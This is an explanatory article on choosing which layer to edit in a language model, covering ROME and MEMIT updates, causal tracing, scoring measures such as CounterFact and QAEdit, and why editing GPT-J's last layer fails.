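# Choosing which layer to edit in a language model

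## What it means to edit a fact at one layer

Knowledge editing is a family of techniques for changing one fact in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. For instance, a model may still name a former head of government as the current one long after an election, and retraining it to correct one answer is expensive. An editing algorithm, called an editor, instead changes a small share of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, to alter the answer to one question while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour as it was.

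A language model's weights are arranged in layers, and the models that researchers usually edit have a few dozen. Most editing methods change the weights in one layer or a few neighbouring ones. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) splits editing into two steps, choosing the layer and then updating its weights. The choice of layer affects both how well the edit installs the new fact and how much else it disturbs.

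### From prompt to prediction

The models discussed here are autoregressive transformers, which take a piece of text and give a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. The standard example in this literature is "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a model should continue with "Seattle". This prompt has nine tokens because "Needle" splits into two, "Need" and "le".

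The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. That vector then goes through the layers in order, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $m$ the output of its MLP, or feed-forward part. The running vector $h$ goes by the name of residual stream. Since layers only ever add, the vector after the last layer equals the embedding plus the sum of all the attention and MLP outputs at that position. What one layer contributes stays in the sum unless a later layer happens to add something that cancels it.

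Attention moves information between positions. It computes its output at one position from the vectors there and at all earlier positions, never from later ones. The MLP works on a single position at a time:

$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)})\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ normalises the vector, $W_{fc}$ expands it, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $W_{proj}$, the down-projection, returns the result to the width of the residual stream. The GPT-2 models use this arrangement. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, attention and MLP run in parallel within a layer, so the MLP's input doesn't include the $a$ term. The best-known editing methods change only $W_{proj}$.

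In the Space Needle prompt, "le" is the last subject token and the first position from which attention can reach the whole name. The model makes its prediction at the final "of", where it multiplies the vector by an output matrix and converts the result into probabilities with the softmax function. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which mostly uses GPT-J, reports a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle" on this prompt. To assign "Seattle" that probability, the model has to move information about the Space Needle from the subject's tokens to "of". Only attention can do this, because an MLP can access only its own position.

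### Facts, edits and editors

Editing papers write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object, for example changing Seattle to Paris. The triple has a direction, so "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" is a separate association, as Meng and colleagues point out, and changing both takes two edits.

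More formally, Datta and colleagues require the edited model $M'$ to return the new answer to a query $Q$ and agree with the original model $M$ on every other query. Taken literally, this would prevent the edit from changing the answer to "Which city has the Space Needle?", even though that answer should change too. In practice, researchers sort the other queries into those whose answers should change with the edit and those whose answers should not, and score the two groups separately.

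Editors come in four families, in the classification of Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*:

- Direct weight updates (Yang and colleagues call them "locate-then-edit") calculate a change to the weights at a chosen place; they include ROME, which writes one fact into the MLP of one layer, and its successor MEMIT, which writes many facts across several layers.
- Fine-tuning continues ordinary gradient training on the new fact, often with a cap on how far each weight may move.
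- Learned editors such as MEND train a second network to turn the fine-tuning gradient into a better weight change.
- Added memories such as GRACE and WISE keep the original weights and put the new answers in extra storage.

### Scoring an edit

One record from CounterFact, the dataset Meng and colleagues built for their paper on ROME, illustrates what the usual measures test. Gazi University is headquartered in Ankara, and the edit is meant to make the model output "Glasgow" instead.

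| Measure | Other names | Prompt | Wanted after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | efficacy, reliability, rewrite score | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" | Glasgow |
| Paraphrase generalisation | generalization, rephrase accuracy | "Gazi University is headquartered in" | Glasgow |
| Specificity | locality, neighbourhood score | "TRT Avaz is based in" | Ankara, as before |
| Portability | robust generalization | "The country where Gazi University has its headquarters is" | the United Kingdom |
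| Fluency | generation entropy | "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by" | readable text without loops |

The portability prompt is an invented illustration, since the CounterFact record has none. The other four prompts come from the record itself.

Edit success looks like the simplest of the five, yet papers compute it in at least three ways. On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues count an edit as successful if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. On the other standard dataset, zsRE, they require the new answer to be the model's top prediction. Hase and colleagues use a graded score, the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

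$$\frac{p_{after} - p_{before}}{1 - p_{before}}$$

Suppose an edit raises the probability of "Glasgow" from nearly zero to 0.05 and lowers that of "Ankara" to 0.04. Under the first rule, the edit is a complete success. Its graded score is about 0.05, and its result under the top-prediction rule depends on whether some third word has a probability above 0.05. Two papers can therefore report quite different success at a given layer for edits that had the same effect on the model.

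An edited model's scores are best compared with the scores of the same model before editing. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, already prefers the false object in 22.2% of CounterFact cases. It prefers the true object in only 78.1% of cases on the neighbourhood prompts, which test specificity. ROME's specificity of 75.4 on that model is therefore a loss of 2.7 points, rather than the 24.6 it would be if the unedited model had scored 100.

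CounterFact has 21,919 records, each with one false statement to insert, two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts. The statements are deliberately false because the model gives such statements low scores before the edit, so a high score afterwards is very likely due to the edit. The neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects with the same true object, like the Ankara broadcaster in the table, because an edit is most likely to have unintended effects on subjects that resemble the edited one.

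zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is an older question-answering dataset whose edits insert true facts. One record pairs the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" with the answer 1958. A reworded question tests generalisation, and a randomly drawn question, here about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended, tests specificity. A question so unrelated to the edit will rarely reveal any damage. After plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues measured a specificity of 23.2 on zsRE, against 24.2 for the unedited model, a drop that looks harmless. On CounterFact, the same kind of fine-tuning cut specificity from 78.1 to 40.4. So a zsRE specificity curve that stays flat from the first layer to the last is weak evidence that depth makes no difference to side effects.

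*Editing Large Language Models* (2023) later introduced portability, which it measures with questions that refer to the subject in another way, reverse the relation, or require one further step of reasoning. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, illustrates the last kind with an edit that changes who is President of the United States, after which the model should also give the new president's party. Papers differ in which questions they include. In *EAMET* (2025), portability covers aliases, questions that need reasoning about the changed fact, and related facts that should also change. Two portability figures are comparable only if the question types match. Some tests include reversed relations, which ROME does not change in the same edit, according to the paper that introduced it.

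Meng and colleagues measure fluency by the entropy of two-word and three-word sequences in text the model generates, which falls when the text repeats itself. The unedited GPT-2 XL scores 626.6, and after editing with one learned editor it scores 383.0. The measure detects little besides repetition. Fifteen volunteers judged text from ROME-edited models somewhat less fluent than text from models edited by capped fine-tuning, although the entropy scores were almost the same, at 621.9 and 621.4 respectively.

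Both datasets are still in use. Datta and colleagues test GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B on them and on three newer datasets (WikiBio, WikiCounterfact and WikiRecent). They choose the best layers by edit success alone, which they consider the most important metric. Other papers combine several of the measures into one score.

### Counting layers

"Early", "middle" and "late" refer to fractions of a model's depth. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, GPT-NeoX 44 and GPT-J 28, so the nineteenth layer is about two fifths of the way through GPT-2 XL but two thirds of the way through GPT-J. The boundaries are not agreed, and "middle" often starts earlier than the word suggests. MEMIT edits GPT-J no later than the ninth layer, which is within the first third of the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) still call the MLPs in this range "mid-layer" in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, while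 Hase and colleagues prefer "early-to-mid-layer".

Papers also differ in where they start numbering layers. The ROME paper's equations use 0 for the embedding and 1 for the first layer, but its layer-by-layer results run from 0 to $L-1$ in a model with $L$ layers, according to an appendix. The MEMIT paper gives its GPT-J range as layers 3 to 8. Hase and colleagues, who number GPT-J's layers from 1 to 28, give the same range as 4 to 9. Their layer 6, which they describe as ROME's default in GPT-J, is therefore layer 5 in the MEMIT paper's numbering. A shift of one hardly affects a claim about thirds of a model, but someone who copies a layer number from a paper into a configuration file could edit the wrong layer.

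### Supplied answers and free writing

Many editing papers score answers by teacher forcing. For example, if the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics and the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the scorer feeds the model both the question and the target, and checks at each step whether the model's top prediction matches the next token of the target. If the model gets the first token wrong, it still receives the right one before it predicts the second. The test also stops where the target stops. People normally use a model through free generation, where each token it produces becomes part of its input. An early mistake can then make the rest of the answer wrong, and the model has to end the answer by itself.

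Yang and colleagues assembled QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three public question-answering sets, and used six editors to correct Llama-2-7b-chat's wrong answers, one edit at a time. When the edited models generated answers freely and another language model judged them, 38.5% were correct on average, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring. The two added-memory editors lower that average considerably (GRACE got 1.2% and WISE 21.6%), and the other four average 52%. Switching from the usual scoring reduced ROME's score from 95.5% to 58.5% and MEMIT's from 92.9% to 55.2%. The drop was smaller on CounterFact, where ROME went from 99.6% to 83.6% on the same model.

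Teacher forcing accounts for only part of this. In a controlled run on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 QAEdit questions, Yang and colleagues changed the scoring one step at a time. ROME's score started at 98.5%. It fell to 93.0% when a plain task instruction was placed before the question, and to 85.1% with free generation. Using a judge that required the whole answer to be right, instead of counting matching tokens, lowered it to 78.3%. Letting the model generate until it stopped on its own lowered it to 55.6%, the largest single drop. The edited models tended to give the right answer and then continue, repeating or contradicting it. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which passes if the scorer cuts it after the first two words. Without the task instruction, the difference between steps was even larger, with free generation lowering ROME's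 score by less than two points and the stopping rule lowering it by almost 48.

These experiments compared editors and did not vary the layer, but they show that the scoring method can change how editors rank. GRACE scored above ROME under the usual method and came last under the realistic one. A ranking of layers might change in the same way. Many of the layer comparisons rely on supplied answers. The graded score of Hase and colleagues uses the probability of one given object, and the CounterFact success score of Meng and colleagues compares the probabilities of two.

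## How an update at one layer changes the model's answer

ROME changes only one matrix, the down-projection $W_{proj}$ of a single layer. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the edited matrix has to produce a different output at "le", one that leads the model to write "Paris" several tokens later. ROME takes the vector that enters the matrix at "le" (the key), searches for an output that would lead to "Paris" (the value), and calculates a change that makes the matrix map the key to the value.

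### Reading the key

In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, and the expanded vector that enters the down-projection has 6,400. Meng and colleagues treat the down-projection $W$ as a linear associative memory, in which multiplying $W$ by a stored key returns roughly that key's value. If the keys are the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values are the columns of $V$, then $WK \approx V$. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.

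The key for an edit, $k_*$, is the expanded vector at the last subject token. It varies with the words in front of the subject, so ROME averages it over short texts $x_j$ that end with the subject $s$:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Meng and colleagues had the model generate twenty random prefixes, half of them five tokens long and half ten. Without prefixes, the combined CounterFact score (the harmonic mean of edit success, paraphrase generalisation and specificity) fell from 89.2 to 86.1 on GPT-2 XL, while longer or more numerous prefixes hardly helped. Reading the key at a token before or after the subject's last token made generalisation or specificity worse. Newer editing methods, such as *SUIT* (2025), also take the key from the subject's last token.

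Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the key contains no information about the words after the subject. It is the same in "The Space Needle is in the city of" as in "The Space Needle was designed by". The edited matrix therefore produces its new output at "le", the last token of the subject, whatever words follow. The key can contain some information about the relation only when the relation comes before the subject, as in "The official religion of Afghanistan is".

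### Finding the value

There is no formula for the output at "le" that makes the model answer "Paris", because the vector has to pass through all the later layers first. ROME finds it by trial. It runs the model on the edit prompt, substitutes a trial vector $z$ for the MLP's output at the last subject token, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log \mathbb{P}_{m:=z}\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] \;+\; D_{KL}\big(\mathbb{P}_{m:=z}[x \mid p'] \,\big\|\, \mathbb{P}[x \mid p']\big)$$

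The first term falls as the new object $o^*$ becomes more probable after the edit prompt $p$. The second term uses another prompt, $p'$, of the form "Space Needle is a", and grows as $z$ moves the model's predictions away from its original ones. The best $z$ becomes the value $v_*$. This search runs for at most 20 steps and changes no weights. A whole edit of GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

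The second term is there because the new output appears in every sentence about the subject. A value chosen only to raise the probability of "Paris" might also make the model describe the Space Needle as a different kind of thing. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift. For example, they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, with a cap on the weight changes, to say that Liberty Island is in Scotland, and the model then described the island as a campus with a medical school.

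The penalty uses only one prompt, which mostly draws out what kind of thing the subject is. It does not directly protect other facts, such as the year the Space Needle opened or the name of its architect. Even with the penalty, the model can describe the subject as the wrong kind of thing after an edit. After a ROME edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL's output described the game as a standard that Microsoft had used for years for Microsoft Office.

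### Writing the pair into the matrix

The new matrix $\hat{W}$ must return $v_*$ for $k_*$ and should otherwise fit the stored pairs as well as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\| \quad \text{such that } \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made $W$ the best least-squares fit, so $WKK^T = VK^T$. Adding the constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ gives $\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $V$. With $C = KK^T$, what remains is $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$, and therefore

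$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ and setting the result equal to $v_*$ then determines $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator is the difference between the output required for the edit and the old matrix's output, and the denominator is a single number. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name.

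Nobody can list the key-value pairs that a trained matrix stores, but the formula needs only $C$, which records how strongly each pair of key dimensions occurs together. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys computed on all kinds of tokens in Wikipedia text.

A case with two dimensions shows what the update does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that the old $W$ returns every key unchanged, and let $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $v_* = (0, 1)$. The denominator is 1, so $\Lambda = (0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$ and

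$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Output before | Output after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | $\Lambda$ |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | $0.6\,\Lambda$ |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | none |

The second key belongs to some other subject that the edit should leave alone. It points partly in the direction of the edited key, and its output moves by 0.6 of $\Lambda$. The third key is perpendicular to the edited one and its output stays the same. For a general $C$, the output for another key $k$ moves by the fraction

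$$p(k_*, k) = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

of the full change $v_* - Wk_*$, as Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive. Side effects grow with this overlap, and over a series of edits they add up.

The matrix $C$ reduces the update's effect in directions that ordinary text uses often. Suppose the two coordinates of a key tend to be large together, so that the off-diagonal entries of $C$ are 0.5 instead of 0. The layer's output for the key (0.6, 0.8), which fits that pattern, then moves by only 0.2 of the full change. But the output for (0, 1), a less typical key that the update did not affect when those entries were 0, now moves by half the full change in the opposite direction.

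### MEMIT and EMMET

ROME shares this trade-off with two editors that write many facts at once, MEMIT and EMMET. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, who developed EMMET, describe all three as optimising one preservation-memorisation objective. The preservation part keeps the outputs for a set of old keys $K_0$ close to what they were, and the memorisation part makes the edited keys $K_E$ return the new values $V_E$. ROME enforces memorisation exactly, for one fact. EMMET enforces it exactly for a whole batch. MEMIT only penalises the error:

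$$\text{minimise } \lambda\|\hat{W}K_0 - WK_0\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K_E - V_E\|^2$$

In the two-dimensional example with $\lambda = 1$, MEMIT would move the output for $k_*$ only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), and the output for (0.6, 0.8) by $0.3\Lambda$ instead of $0.6\Lambda$. A smaller $\lambda$ brings the result closer to ROME's.

Gupta and colleagues restricted MEMIT to a single layer and compared it with a revised version of ROME on 1,000 single CounterFact edits. The combined scores were 89.5 and 89.6 on GPT-2 XL, 92.3 for both on GPT-J, and 90.9 and 91.7 on Llama-2-7b, where MEMIT generalised less well to paraphrases. So when the two editors give different results in ordinary use, the number of layers they edit is a more likely reason than their objectives, at least for single edits.

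### How much keys overlap in real models

Hu and colleagues computed the overlap $p$ for every pair among 128 CounterFact facts, in all layers of eleven models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-13B. Most values were close to zero, which is what an editor needs, but every layer of every model had some pairs that overlapped. In the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, they compared layers by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values lie near the average and a few lie far from it. Kurtosis was higher in early layers than in late ones, which they take to mean that keys overlap more in late layers.

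That reading needs some care, because kurtosis describes the shape of the distribution rather than the size of the overlaps. A layer in which nearly all pairs have no overlap and a few have complete overlap gets a high value, and for those few pairs an edit would be disastrous. GPT-J's first layer (layer 0 in the paper's numbering) looks like this. Seven pairs of facts there have an overlap of 1.00, and the next highest value is 0.13. One pair concerns the University of Washington twice. The others have different subjects:

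- Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky
- Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud
- Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov and Nikolay Nekrasov
- Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1
- Kingdom of Afghanistan and Afghanistan
- Independent State of Croatia and Croatia

Hu and colleagues attribute this to related knowledge, such as both Vladimirs being native speakers of Russian, but the names' endings suggest a simpler cause. GPT-J runs attention and MLP in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token's embedding. If two names end in the same token, their keys at that layer are identical, whatever the names refer to. This is an inference from the architecture, but it would explain both the perfect scores and the sudden drop to 0.13. It also fits the results for the GPT-2 models, whose first MLP comes after a round of attention. In those models, the overlap between the two operating systems ranges from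 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model and which system is edited.

According to the formula, changing Mayakovsky's native language to French at this layer would change the MLP's output for Bukovsky by exactly the same amount. Hu and colleagues expect the model to call Bukovsky a French speaker too. A second ROME edit that gave Bukovsky a different language would overwrite the first. EMMET could not make both edits in one batch, because their shared key cannot return two values.

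Too little overlap also causes trouble when two keys refer to the same subject. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the keys of 100 CounterFact subjects in LLaMA-2 with the keys of altered versions, using a similarity measure that also weights by $C^{-1}$. The original key has a similarity of 1.0. When they reworded the subject or shuffled its tokens, similarity generally fell below 0.4, in some cases to the level of random keys. When they put 512 tokens of unrelated text in front, it ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. In one of their examples, an edit that moves Slovenia to Antarctica may fail when the prompt says "Republic of Slovenia". The keys of Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, however, overlapped, although an edit to one should not affect the other.

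The usual paraphrase score is weak evidence that an edit will work for other names for the same subject. CounterFact's paraphrases keep the subject's exact wording and change the text around it, so the key at the last subject token stays fairly similar. A high score at some layer means that the edit still works when a new question uses the same name.

### What changes with depth

If the account above is right, the key for the Space Needle at GPT-J's first layer is just the key for its last token, "le", so an edit there would add the same vector at every "le" in any text. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts would seldom reveal this, because the names of other sights in Seattle rarely end in that token. Some layers later, attention has added information from "Space" and "Need", so the key can differ from the keys for other words that end in "le".

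The key may not keep improving in deeper layers. The model also uses the vector at "le" to predict the next token, perhaps "is" or "was", and near the end of the model this could affect the key more than the tower's identity does. This is also an inference. Hu and colleagues compare different subjects layer by layer, while Yan and colleagues test how stable a subject's key is but do not compare layers. Neither measurement shows at which layer a key best separates its subject from others while staying the same across contexts.

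Depth also determines how much more processing the new value receives. An edit at GPT-J's sixth layer (counting from 1) has 22 layers after it, and one at the 25th has three. With many layers left, the value can act like a changed description of the subject, from which later MLPs work out other properties. Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit the 18th of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers so that the model would place Liberty Island in Scotland. The model then wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond, which the edit had not mentioned. A value inserted just before the end has to be closer to the answer word itself, because few layers remain to process it. No experiment here isolates this difference between early and late edits.

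The layers after the edited one can also spread a disturbance. Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J by sampling texts from the unedited model after the prompt "{subject} is a" and measuring how much less probable those texts became after an edit. Edits at later layers generally lowered their probability less. This may be because a late edit has less opportunity to change how the model identifies the subject, but the result doesn't prove that the number of remaining layers is the reason.

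Whatever the value contains, attention has to carry it from "le" to the final "of". Only layers after the edited one can do so, and by then earlier layers may already have delivered information that favours "Seattle". An edit to a later layer cannot take that back. Yan and colleagues describe editing as additive for a similar reason: the old association stays in the matrix, and the new value has to outweigh it. For the simplest case, where a single attention layer connects the edited MLP to the prediction, they derive the condition

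$$(w_{t_*} - w_t)^T W_V (v_* - v_o) > \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$$

Here $w_{t_*}$ and $w_t$ are the output vectors for "Paris" and "Seattle", $W_V$ is the matrix that attention applies to the information it moves between tokens, and $v_o$ is the old value. In the scores that go into the softmax, $\epsilon_1$ is the lead "Seattle" has before the edit and $\epsilon_2$ is the lead "Paris" should have afterwards. So the change in value must point towards "Paris" and be large enough to erase the first lead and create the second. The inequality leaves out the attention weight from "of" to "le", which is at most 1 and usually well below it, so the real requirement is stricter. The condition does not apply directly to an edit in a middle layer, because the change can reach "of" by many routes and later MLPs can strengthen it.

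### Why ROME fails at GPT-J's last layer

Hase and colleagues edited 652 facts that GPT-J already got right, repeating each edit at nine of its 28 layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, counting from 1). ROME's average rewrite score, the graded measure of edit success, was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except layer 28.

The model's structure suggests an explanation, though no experiment has confirmed it. The edited MLP in layer 28 changes the vector at "le", but there is no later attention to carry that change to other positions. The change could therefore affect only the prediction of the token after "le", so the prediction at "of" stays the same.

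The failure should already appear during the search for $v_*$. Nothing that ROME substitutes at "le" in the last layer can alter the probability of "Paris" at the end of the prompt, so the gradient of the first term is zero. The gradient of the penalty is also zero, because the model computes its prediction for "Space Needle is a" at "a". The search therefore ends with a value close to the old one, and inserting it barely changes the matrix. Running attention before the MLP, as GPT-2 does, would make no difference, because the last attention step would still run before the edited MLP produces its output.

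This limitation comes from where ROME takes its key, and the last layer can still be edited. Fine-tuning the same matrix can act directly on the vector at "of", and so could a version of ROME that took its key there. ROME itself might also work when a prompt ends with the subject's name, because the model then makes its prediction at the last subject token.

ROME still scored above 96% when it edited layer 25 of GPT-J, which has only three layers after it. This suggests that an edit needs little attention in later layers to succeed. Hase and colleagues tested nothing between layers 25 and 28, so their results do not show whether the score declines over the last few layers or drops sharply only at the end. Across most of GPT-J's depth, the choice of layer makes little difference to ROME's edit success on the original prompt. That score doesn't measure the problems expected from a poor choice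 of layer, such as keys shared by unrelated names.

### The size of the update

The formula for $\hat{W}$ also determines how far the weights move:

$$\|\hat{W} - W\| = \frac{\|v_* - Wk_*\| \, \|C^{-1}k_*\|}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The update is larger when the required output is farther from the current one and when the key $k_*$ is shorter. Halving the key's length doubles the update if the required change in output stays the same. Both the required change and the key's length depend on the layer. Writing a fact about a subject therefore takes a larger update at a layer whose MLP responds only weakly to that subject.

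Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *WilKE*, found that some CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J at ROME's default layers (the 18th and 6th respectively, counting from 1) sharply increased the norm of the edited matrix, even when each was the only edit to a fresh model. For four facts that caused this jump in both models, they repeated the single edit at different layers and compared the norm before and after. The size of the change depended on the layer, and they recommend a layer other than the default for these facts. In such cases, causal tracing, which looks for the internal states that matter most to an answer, pointed to earlier MLPs. The edits still received respectable scores when tested one at a time, so edit success does not reveal the damage.

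These four facts cannot show which layers are better in general, because the researchers picked them for going wrong at the default layer. ROME's original procedure, rather than the layer, may also have caused some of the problems. In *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), Gupta and colleagues introduced a revised version, r-ROME, and compared its updates with the original's on 5,000 separate GPT-J edits. They report that r-ROME is more stable and does not make models collapse. If the original procedure caused some of the jumps, a comparison of layers with r-ROME would show smaller differences than the plots for these four facts.

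## Why causal tracing pointed to the middle layers

ROME's default layers come from an experiment on unedited models. Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to find the internal states that a model depends on when it recalls a fact. They garbled the subject's name so that the model tended to lose the right answer, then repaired one internal state at a time to see which repairs brought the answer back. Apart from states right before the prediction, the most helpful states to repair were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

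### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing puts the same prompt through the model under three conditions:

- In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" as usual, and the experimenter records the vector $h_i^{(l)}$ at every token and layer.
- In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The rest of the prompt stays intact, so the model can still tell that a city should follow, but it has lost much of the information about which one.
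- In the restored run, the embeddings are just as noisy, but the experimenter overwrites the vector at one token and one layer with its clean version. The model computes everything after that point normally.

Let $\mathbb{P}[o]$, $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ and $\mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o]$ be the probabilities of the correct object $o$ in the clean, corrupted and restored runs. The total effect (TE) is how much probability the noise removes, and the indirect effect (IE) of a state is how much of it returns when that state is restored:

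$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o] \qquad\qquad \text{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

When Hase and colleagues traced the Space Needle prompt in GPT-J, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one vector at the token "le" raised the probability to 0.401, that vector would have an indirect effect of 0.4.

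The noise has to be strong. Meng and colleagues set its standard deviation to three times that of the token embeddings. When they used noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings, the answers changed so little that there was hardly anything to restore.

A large indirect effect means that restoring the clean vector is enough to recover much of the correct answer's probability once the rest of the model processes it. It doesn't show that the layer's weights contain the fact, because restoring the vector at layer 15 also restores whatever the earlier layers added at that token.

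### What the traces showed

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could already complete correctly. They used the model to generate continuations of CounterFact prompts, kept those in which the right object appeared before any other capitalised word, and cut each text just before that object. They then corrupted each text ten times, with fresh noise each time. This lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a drop they report as an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

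Restoring single vectors had strong effects in two places. One, unsurprisingly, was at the end of the prompt in the last layers. The other was at the last subject token in the middle layers. The effect there peaked at layer 15 (counting from 0), where restoring one clean vector brought back 8.7 points on average, almost half of the total effect.

To find out whether MLPs or attention produced this, they restored the outputs of each separately. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect, which they took as a sign that the information accumulates over many layers. They therefore restored the MLP or attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time, from four below the plotted layer to five above it.

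| What they restored | Where | Layer at the peak (from 0) | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual-stream vector | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 points |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token | 17 | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | not given | 1.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt | 32 | about 8.0 points |

The last figure follows from the restored probability of 16.5%. For editing, the relevant comparison is 6.6 against 1.6, because both figures are for ten outputs at the same token. The paper's appendix lists the restored probability for the layer-15 vector as 15.0%, which would make its effect only 6.5 points. This is probably a slip, since 15.0% is the value for the MLP windows.

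When Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject, the effects became somewhat smaller but stayed at the last subject token. This suggests that the last subject token does not stand out only because it is the last one with noise on it.

Individual facts can differ widely from these averages. Picking the best token and the best window of MLPs separately for each fact brings the probability back to 23.6% on average, close to the original 27.0%, while the best single choice for all facts gives 15.0%. Part of this gap is chance, because picking the highest of many noisy values overstates the effect, but some facts clearly depend on a different token. The decisive token was "Windows" for the developer of Windows Media Player and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. ROME takes its key from the last subject token even in such cases.

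GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX showed a similar pattern, but the effects peaked at different layers. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers mattered more at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues suggest that the weights in those attention layers may hold more of the factual associations in these models, or that a model with fewer layers has to gather the words of a name more quickly.

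### Cutting out the MLPs

A clean vector at a low layer might already contain information that leads to "Seattle", or it might only identify the Space Needle well enough for later MLPs to supply that information. Restoring the vector cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the later MLPs also respond to it.

Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the restoration while holding each MLP's output at that token to its value from the corrupted run. The clean vector they inserted could then influence the answer only through paths that bypassed those MLPs.

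With the MLP outputs frozen, the clean vectors lost their effect at the lowest layers but kept most of it at higher layers. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such difference. The low-layer vectors therefore seem to need the MLPs above them, while the higher ones seem to already contain what attention will pass on. Meng and colleagues place the start of this transition at about layer 18. The experiment adds evidence that middle MLPs contribute to recall, whereas the earlier traces could show only that clean information was present.

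The weakness of freezing the MLPs is that each one still adds an output computed for a garbled name to the residual stream. A vector restored at layer 5 has 42 such outputs added to it, while one restored at layer 30 has only 17. Some of the loss at low layers could come from this interference rather than from the missing recall.

### The localised-fact hypothesis

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the MLPs in the middle layers receive a vector identifying the subject, and that they output properties the model has memorised about it. In their account, these outputs add up at the last subject token, and attention in the high layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. In the Space Needle example, the middle MLPs would add "is in Seattle", along with other properties, at "le", and later attention would copy the sum to "of".

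The idea that MLPs store knowledge predates ROME. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Geva, Schuster and colleagues described an MLP's first matrix as producing keys and its second as returning the matching values. They looked at individual neurons, whereas Meng and colleagues treat the whole second matrix (the down-projection) as one linear memory, and ROME's formula relies on that assumption.

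Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing only has to find the right range of layers, and an editor can use any layer in it. This would also explain how ROME can write a fact into one layer even though the traces suggest that the original information built up over many layers.

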